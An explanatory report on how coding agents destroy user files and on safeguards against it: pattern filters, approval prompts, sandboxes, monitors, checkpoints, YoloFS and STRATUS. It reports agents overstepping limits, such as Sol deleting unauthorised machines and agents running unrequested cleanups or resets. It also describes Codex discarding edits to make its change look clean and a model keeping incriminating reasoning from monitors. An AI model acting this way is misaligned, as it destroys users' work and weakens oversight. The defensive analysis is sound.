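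Reading the same path shows that the folder exists, but not whether it is where the user wanted it, which was probably the problem in Gupta's case, so the script also prints the full location. That line only helps if the agent reads it before moving anything. The agent would therefore have to split the script into two tool calls, which adds one more round with the model.

A check after a deletion comes too late, so the agent has to read the target first. In Bash, it can replace the deletion command with `printf '%s\n'`, which prints each name on its own line. When Claude Code deleted LovesWorkin's home directory, this would have been the harmless version:

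`printf '%s\n' tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The last line of the output would have been the full path of the home directory. If the agent changes nothing else in the command, `rm` receives the same names. For cloud resources, `terraform plan -destroy` similarly shows what would be deleted.

The evidence that agents benefit from such checks is indirect. In the failed runs studied by Zhao and colleagues, many agents were still running checks after the checks could no longer change the outcome. In tests by Do and colleagues, prompt rules about inspecting files beforehand made little difference. A harness or tool that always runs the check is therefore likely to work better than an instruction to run it.

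### Commands that stop instead of overwriting

In the shop example, `cp --no-clobber template.db shop.db` would have preserved the orders. But depending on the version, `cp` may skip the file silently and return zero, so the agent could still think it had replaced the database. Recent versions have `--update=none-fail`, which reports the skipped file as an error.

Bash has a similar protection against overwriting a file with a program's output. The command `python report.py > orders.csv` empties `orders.csv` before the program starts, so the old contents are lost even if the program crashes immediately. After `set -o noclobber`, Bash reports an error and leaves the file unchanged.

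These options take almost no effort to use, but they work only if somebody turns them on. Bash normally ignores aliases in the non-interactive shells that many harnesses start, so defining `cp` as an alias for `cp --no-clobber` may not affect an agent's commands. The options also vary between systems, and the `mv` that comes with macOS has no `-t`. An agent that gets an error about an existing file can still delete the file and try again, but the error gives it a reason to look at the file first.

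The `pipefail` option in the script's first line makes the two counting pipelines return a failure if `find` fails. Without it, if `find` could not read a subfolder, `wc` would still print a count that was too low and exit with status zero. A harness could turn the option on for every command. In the experiments with outdated instruction files, the shell would then have returned a failure when agents piped a broken test command through `tail`.

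`pipefail` causes some false alarms. In `find / -name '*.log' | head -1`, `head` exits after printing one name, and the operating system may kill `find` when it tries to print more. The pipeline then returns 141 even though the user has the name they asked for. `pipefail` also doesn't show which command failed, but Bash keeps each command's exit status in the variable `PIPESTATUS`, which the agent can print immediately after the pipeline runs.

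### Blocking commands by pattern

A harness can compare each command with a list of dangerous patterns before running it, which is fast and needs no second model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives some candidates, warning that simple instructions like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can mask `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` or a forced push. The Git commands can delete untracked files, discard uncommitted edits and overwrite shared history.

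A simple filter makes mistakes in both directions. Here is what would happen with a rule that blocks every command containing `rm -rf`:

| Command | Blocked? | What the command does |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf node_modules` | Yes | Deletes downloaded packages, which the developer can normally install again |
| `grep -r "rm -rf" docs` | Yes | Searches for text |
| `rm -fr ~` | No | Deletes the home directory |
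| `find ~ -delete` | No | Deletes the home directory |
| `python3 cleanup.py` | No | Depends on the script |

A better filter would split the command into its parts, as a shell does. It would recognise `-fr` and ignore text in a search, but it still couldn't determine what a variable will contain when the command runs.

That gap matters in practice. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, described the most common pattern in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the home directory, to define a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Two invented commands show how small the difference can be:

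- `HOME=$(mktemp -d); ./run-tests; rm -rf "$HOME"`
- `HOME=$(mktemp -d) ./run-tests; rm -rf "$HOME"`

`mktemp -d` creates a temporary folder and prints its path. In the first line, `HOME` keeps the new value, so `rm` deletes the temporary folder. The second line has no semicolon after the assignment, so Bash applies the new value only to `./run-tests`, and `rm` deletes the user's real home directory. A filter that looks for `rm -rf "$HOME"` either blocks both commands, including the harmless one, or allows both.

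The Decoder reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and promised extra safeguards. According to 0dev, OpenAI later instructed Codex not to reuse system variables and strengthened its automated checks on deletion commands. This is only weak evidence because 0dev is an anonymous summary.

### What a user can see in an approval prompt

An approval prompt shows the user a command and waits for an answer. Many experienced reviewers would probably approve the second command above. The danger of Crane's deletion request and Grigorev's `terraform destroy` wasn't visible in the text of the commands either, because it depended on what the volume ID and the state file referred to.

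Prompts also take attention, and users tend to approve frequent ones out of habit, as the Antigravity user wrote. Tenten, a site for developers, recommends that approval requests for irreversible actions show the target, scope and expected change. For `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the prompt would show the full path and the number of files in it. A user who expected to remove a temporary folder would probably notice `/home/anna` and 200,000 files. The harness would have to collect this information with the same variable values and in the same folder as the real command, or the prompt could show the wrong target.

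The confirmation prompt can also fail. CleverAgents' *fix(migration): reject migrations on prompt failure instead of auto-approving* describes a bug in a small project's code for database changes. The program was supposed to ask before making a destructive change, but if the prompt caused any error, a catch-all rule treated the change as approved. One possible cause was a broken standard input, which a program uses to read typed answers. When an agent runs a command, there is often nobody to type an answer, so the safeguard was least reliable where an agent would need it. The fix rejects the change if the prompt fails or nobody can answer, unless the user has already turned on automatic approval.

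### Prisma's rule for AI agents

Prisma (2025) added a check for coding agents to version 6.15.0 of its database toolkit, released on 27 August 2025. The command-line tool detects when Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Replit or certain other agents are running it. If one of them tries `prisma migrate reset --force`, which drops and recreates the database, the tool stops with an error.

Prisma expects the agent to explain the command, warn the user that it irreversibly destroys all data, and find out whether the database is for development or production. The agent must then ask for explicit consent. If the user agrees, the agent sets the variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again.

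The agent therefore unlocks the command itself, and Prisma's tool cannot verify that the user agreed. An agent that mistakes production for a test database could also mislead the user into approving the wrong deletion. The rule works only for agents that the tool recognises. However, the variable's name is so explicit that an agent is unlikely to set it by accident, and a false claim of consent would be easy to find in the log.

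Prisma's new error is better than its old ones, which named the option for bypassing a warning, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`, when the tool blocked a command because nobody was there to answer the warning. Prisma writes that an agent's goal is a successful exit code, so it follows the instructions in the error. In the company's example, a request about one schema field ended with 87 dropped tables because the project's settings pointed to production. A developer might have stopped at the words "data loss", but the message gave an agent trying to finish the task its next command.

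### Training agents to leave a user's changes alone

OpenAI observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. An agent that finds a file in an unexpected state may mistake the change for an error and undo it. So during training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving them in place.

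The company also built a test of whether a model preserves such changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder version with long sessions, in which the agent has to undo its own work but keep the user's. Higher scores are better, and 1 is the maximum:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Reverts its own work perfectly | Preserves the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
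| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the first test but almost completely failed the second. A good avoidance score on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when it is asked to clean up.

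The largest improvement in the first test, from 0.76 to 0.88, also has two possible causes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports both the same kind of training and new instructions in the Codex command-line tool to clarify conflicting edits with the user. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped the additional prompting for caution and relied on training instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance and the smaller Luna model scored 0.73, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of tests. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi called this a scary place to see performance go backwards, but welcomed the move from prompting to training. Because OpenAI changed the model and the prompt together, the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the training was worse.

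An agent can avoid overwriting data by doing nothing, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both avoids overwriting data and completes the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 each scored 0.44 on this measure. If this score and the avoidance score are shares of the same runs, Sol met both conditions in 44% of them, avoided overwriting data but failed the task in 39%, and overwrote something in 17%. OpenAI plants the data in these tasks to provoke mistakes, so overwriting should be much less common in ordinary work.

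These tests mostly measure whether an agent leaves other people's edits alone, not what it does after misreading a result. A case from OpenAI's internal use of Sol is closer to that problem. A user had authorised Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names in one namespace (a group of named resources), so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes there and force-removed worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git project. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

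The search correctly showed that the names weren't there. The sensible conclusion was that Sol had looked in the wrong place or that the machines no longer existed, and neither would have justified deleting other machines.

### Better models or limits outside them

The strongest argument for relying on better models is that a model can consider the whole situation. A pattern list can't evaluate a new Python script, and few users will inspect hundreds of commands in a session. Models have also improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Tenten cites an OpenAI test of computer use in which unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra.

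A newer model is not always safer. OpenAI found that Sol took seriously harmful actions more often than the older GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. To compare the models, OpenAI had each one continue recorded internal sessions while another model simulated the tool results, so no real data was at risk.

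Training also can't help much when the agent is wrong about a command's target. A model that has learned to protect a user's files may still delete a home directory that it believes is a temporary folder, because it has no reason to refuse a command that seems harmless. This may partly explain why models in the *SABER* safety benchmark rarely gave a justified refusal before carrying out an unsafe action (Vaughan, 2026).

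A separate model can read the agent's reasoning and look for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made them easier to detect. But OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, though this finding is about reasoning in general, not planned deletions specifically. An agent acting on a false premise may also describe a deletion as routine cleanup, and the monitor would then need other information to flag it.

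In a sandbox, by contrast, the operating system limits what a command can do, whether or not the model's reasoning is correct. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), commands that Codex runs on a user's own machine have no network access by default and can edit files only in the current workspace. With those limits, the mistaken `rm -rf "$HOME"` could not have deleted files in the home directory outside the workspace.

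Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, argues that the Sol deletions prove the need for such limits, because every reported case happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. In one case, Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac. In another, described in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Sol finished Joey Kudish's task correctly and then started a cleanup he hadn't requested. Kudish said a subagent received a wrong or incomplete path and began deleting his home directory.

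Sottiaux wrote that the deletions "most commonly" occurred without these protections, which does not quite prove that the protections reduce the risk. A fair comparison would need the number of people who work with and without them. Still, it is clear how a sandbox would have prevented the deletions outside the project.

Sandboxes also block legitimate work, which is why people turn them off. When the model can't run a command inside the sandbox, Codex lets the user approve running it outside. An agent that is sure of its target may then treat a denied deletion as one more obstacle and ask for approval, leaving the user to decide.

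The computer-use test suggests that better models and outside checks work best together. Tenten reports that Auto-Review, an automated check on an agent's actions, reduced unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% with Sol, the weaker model, and from 2.4% to 1.8% with Astra. These figures are second-hand, and they cover computer use in general, so they don't measure how many deletions the review would prevent.

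Limits enforced outside the model are safer for commands that can destroy the only copy of something, because they still work when the model is confidently wrong. But they have to cover the place where the data is stored. A sandbox that allowed changes anywhere in the project would still have let the agent replace `shop.db`.

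## Undoing an agent's file changes

If the shop owner had kept a copy of `shop.db` from before the agent's repair, restoring the orders would have taken a few minutes. Many users have no such copy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files. Among the reports that gave the outcome, 31% described damage that was easy to reverse, 29% described damage that took substantial effort to reverse, such as restoring a backup, and 40% described a permanent partial or total loss.

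### What the 290 reports contain

The researchers collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

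Writes account for 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits, deletions for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. A safeguard that only checks for deletion commands therefore misses the largest group. In 42% of these reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder. In 68% of the reports that showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

These are shares of reported incidents, and few people report a file they quickly restored, so the 40% is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general. It also includes leaks, which no backup can reverse. The list may still contain a duplicate or two. For example, one entry is a Reddit post about Antigravity emptying a D: drive with `rmdir /s /q`, and another is a security site's analysis of what looks like the same event.

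### Real files replaced by fragments

A common kind of harmful write replaces a file's full text with a short placeholder, called a stub. Many harnesses have one tool that edits part of a file and another that writes a whole file. Suppose a project log has 2,000 lines and the agent's reading tool returns only the first 500. If the agent adds a line and saves the result with the whole-file tool, the log will have 501 lines. The tool reports success because it wrote exactly what the agent sent.

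*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists a report in which Gemini CLI overwrote large files with the fragments it had read, then made the loss worse by trying to recover them with `git checkout`. In another report, Gemini CLI tried to replace a passage and failed, which did no damage, but it then rewrote the whole file with incomplete content. Gemini CLI has also proposed edits with "(rest of methods ...)" in place of real code. The model may have learned this from explanations in which people abbreviate code the same way.

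Google has since changed Gemini CLI to steer the models towards the editing tool for small changes, according to the *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) for version 0.43.0, from May 2026. The notes give speed and precision as the reasons and don't mention lost text.

Stubs can also come from the operating system. To save space, a Mac may keep a file's contents only in iCloud and leave a placeholder on the disk. In one report, Claude Cowork copied a folder of these placeholders with `cp -a` and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty, so the deletion destroyed 110 legal documents. Counting the files would not have revealed the problem.

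### How a reset removes the user's work

Git can restore an earlier version of a file, but it doesn't record whether the user or the agent typed a line, so using it to undo the agent's changes can also remove the user's.

In an invented example, Anna last committed her project on Monday. On Wednesday she asks an agent to change a price calculation. The agent breaks the formula and also adds a line to her report script, so she tells it to undo its changes. It runs `git reset --hard`, which returns the project to the last commit:

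| File | Anna's work since Monday | The agent's change | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prices.py` | None | A broken formula | Monday's version, as she wanted |
| `report.py` | 150 new lines | One line | Monday's version, without her 150 lines |
| `tax.py` | A new file, added with `git add` but not committed | None | Deleted |
| `notes.md` | A new file that Git does not track | None | Unchanged |

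Git prints the name of the commit it has returned to and exits with zero. The tests pass too, because Monday's version worked. If the agent then runs `git clean -fd` to tidy up, it also deletes `notes.md`, and `git status` reports a clean working tree. Every check the agent is likely to make indicates that the undo succeeded.

Anna can probably get `tax.py` back, because `git add` stored its contents and `git fsck --lost-found` can find them. Git never stored the 150 lines of `report.py`, so her best hope is her editor's own history.

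The agent could have run `git restore prices.py` and removed its one line from `report.py` by hand. If it needed a clean folder, it could have run `git stash -u`, which would have saved everyone's changes, including the untracked file. If Anna had committed all her work just before the session, even the hard reset would have been safe.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists at least 12 cases in which an agent discarded uncommitted work with `git reset`, `git checkout`, `git restore` or `git clean`. Gemini CLI deleted 11.5 hours of work this way, and Claude Code destroyed two days of infrastructure code by resetting a folder while several instances were working. Codex discarded a user's unrelated edits so that its proposed change would look clean. Stashed work can be lost too. One user lost three days of it when Claude Code ran `git stash drop` despite a written rule against it.

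### What each kind of undo misses

| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git commits | Committed versions of tracked files | Work since the last commit, ignored files and anything outside the repository |
| Checkpoints in a coding tool | The project's files at certain steps of a session | Often ignored files, files elsewhere and changes between checkpoints |
| Filesystem snapshots | Every file in the chosen part of the disk, whichever program changed it | Changes since the last snapshot |
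| Delayed deletion | Deleted items, for a limited time | Overwritten files, and deletions by a route without the delay |

**Git.** Developers usually tell Git to ignore files with passwords, and often local databases too, so Git usually can't restore them. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can delete, as Craig's agent did through a junction. In another case, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the top of a repository instead of the build folder and destroyed `.git`, including at least 76 commits that existed nowhere else. It then discarded all the code while trying to recover.

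Some coding tools automatically save checkpoints of the project, often in a separate Git repository that leaves the project's own history unchanged. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls this a shadow Git repository. Cline, an agent for code editors, makes a checkpoint after each file change and terminal command. If the user has turned the feature on, Hermes, another agent, makes one before it writes a file or runs a terminal command that it recognises as destructive.

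OPENDEV, the harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, keeps two records for undoing file changes. A log stores the earlier contents of each file the agent changed through the harness's own tools. The log doesn't cover changes made by shell commands, so OPENDEV also saves the project to a shadow repository with `git add .` at every step that modifies files. That command normally skips files that Git ignores, so if a shell command overwrites an ignored password file, neither record is likely to have the old version.

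An undo can also reverse changes the agent didn't make. Suppose an agent edits a file at 10:00 and the user edits it at 10:30. Restoring the version from before 10:00 removes both edits. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a shell that takes instructions in plain language, suggests giving each file a version number so the shell can detect the later edit and ask the user what to do. *ACRFence* (2026) lists reports that Cursor's undo reverted the work of unrelated agents.

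Restoring only the files leaves the model with a prompt in which its edits still exist, so it starts again from a false premise. Rewinding only the conversation leaves changes on disk that the prompt doesn't mention. Cline lets the user restore either or both. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of the abandoned attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

Checkpoints sometimes fail when the user needs them. According to reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a damaged shadow repository disabled Cline's checkpoints in every project on the machine. In another case, Cursor deleted most of a project and then crashed, and the checkpoints were lost with the chat history.

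**Filesystem snapshots.** ZFS and Btrfs, two filesystems used mainly on servers and Linux machines, can save the state of a whole disk or folder tree as a snapshot. A snapshot saved one user's Git history after Gemini CLI deleted a backup of it, `.git.bak`. But rolling back to a snapshot undoes the changes made by every program, not just the agent. If the last snapshot is from 10:00 and the agent deletes a folder at 10:50, rolling back also removes whatever the user wrote in those 50 minutes. Copying the missing folder out of the snapshot avoids this. Most people would also have to move their data to a new filesystem before they could use these snapshots.

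Delayed deletion, through a recycle bin or a waiting period like Railway's, gives users time to notice a mistake and needs no preparation by them. However, it can't restore overwritten files, and writes outnumber deletions in the reports. On a personal computer, if `rm` is replaced with a command that moves files to the bin, an agent can also still delete files permanently by the same routes that get past a command filter.

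### A filesystem that holds the changes back

The same researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. It works like this:

1. The harness runs each of the agent's commands through YoloFS. The agent sees the user's files in their usual places.
2. When a command opens a file for writing, YoloFS creates a separate version and leaves the original alone. Deleting a file only marks its path as absent from the agent's view, and renaming it changes an entry in a table.
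3. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, modified, renamed or deleted.
4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned state in case the return was itself a mistake.
5. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent cannot do this itself.

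Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS also pauses a command that tries to open a protected file and asks the user. The rule applies to the file's path, so an agent can't get around it by switching from `cat` to a Python script.

In the shop example, `cp template.db shop.db` would have written the empty template to the separate store. A message that `shop.db` had changed probably wouldn't have stopped the agent, because it intended to change that file. The orders would have survived because the real `shop.db` would have stayed unchanged until the owner's review.

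The tests show a similar limit. The researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a code checker that deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 failed ten and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it saw the changes and accepted them. One of these tasks had a script that copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. The user could still reject the changes in all three.

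Destructive fixes resemble those three tasks more than the other eight, because an agent that deletes a file to repair something expects to see that file in the list of deletions. The score of 8 out of 11 therefore probably overstates how often agents would catch their own bad repairs, which makes the user's review more important. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot.

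On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS cut the average number of interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, the same as for Codex with its own sandbox. That count leaves out the review at the end. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, far more than anyone would read through.

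YoloFS has little effect on speed. Reading and writing a 1 GB file took within 2% of the time it took on ext4, the usual Linux filesystem. The kernel test ran at normal speed apart from an extra 3.5 seconds for the final commit. OverlayFS, an existing Linux filesystem that can also hold changes in a separate layer, was 18% slower than YoloFS in that test and could not go beyond about 50 snapshots.

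YoloFS does not run on Windows, where many of the emptied drives were. Its review step could also lose work. When a user accepts the agent's version of a file, the published commit procedure overwrites the original without checking whether the user has edited it during the session, so the user could apparently lose those edits.

### Changes that have left the disk

None of these methods can undo a payment, an email or a change to a cloud database. *ACRFence* describes an agent that transfers money and then hits an error. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again. This time the model generates a different reference number, so the bank accepts the request as a new payment. Restoring the checkpoint makes a duplicate more likely because it also erases the agent's record of the first transfer.

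Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested a related case in which a service completes a request but its confirmation never arrives. The agent sees only a timeout. In 2,880 pairs of runs, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. The result depended partly on what the harness did next:

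| Recovery method | Recovered, out of cases completed without the fault | Runs with a duplicated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Send it again with a key that identifies repeats | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Keep a local journal of requests | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The journal hardly helped, because it recorded what the agent had sent but not whether the service had acted on it. The keys worked perfectly in the three tasks where the service checked them and had no effect in the others. There were only 12 tasks, so the overall advantage of the keys was not statistically reliable. Commercial models showed the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

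### Undo as a condition of acting

A stricter approach is to let an agent take only reversible actions. This is still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory or state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud services without a human. Every action they take must have a matching undo operation. STRATUS refuses actions that have none or converts them into recoverable ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It records each change on a stack and, if a repair fails, reverses the changes from newest to oldest. Only one agent may change the system at a time, and a repair can have at most 20 commands.

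To decide whether a repair has failed, STRATUS compares the severity of the fault before and after it:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w* are positive numbers, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. STRATUS keeps the repair if severity is no higher at the end than at the start, and otherwise undoes it. In one of the study's examples, an upgrade temporarily raises severity from 15 to 22 but brings it down to 11 by the end, so STRATUS keeps it. A faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state.

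Using GPT-4o, now an old model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. So retrying helped little unless the agent could first undo its last attempt. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it fits the incidents in which one failed repair led to a worse one. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. That result is less convincing, because in eight problems STRATUS benefited from artificial faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected component.

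The severity score doesn't measure whether the data are still there. A shop with an empty order table can have no alerts and healthy machines, so STRATUS would keep the repair that emptied it. Protection against data loss then depends on the undo operations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems.

The rule would have blocked the PocketOS agent's `volumeDelete` request, since Railway's documentation described the deletion as permanent. But the harness would have had to recognise that a web request sent with `curl` would delete a disk, and Chen and colleagues warn that their rules may not catch every destructive action.
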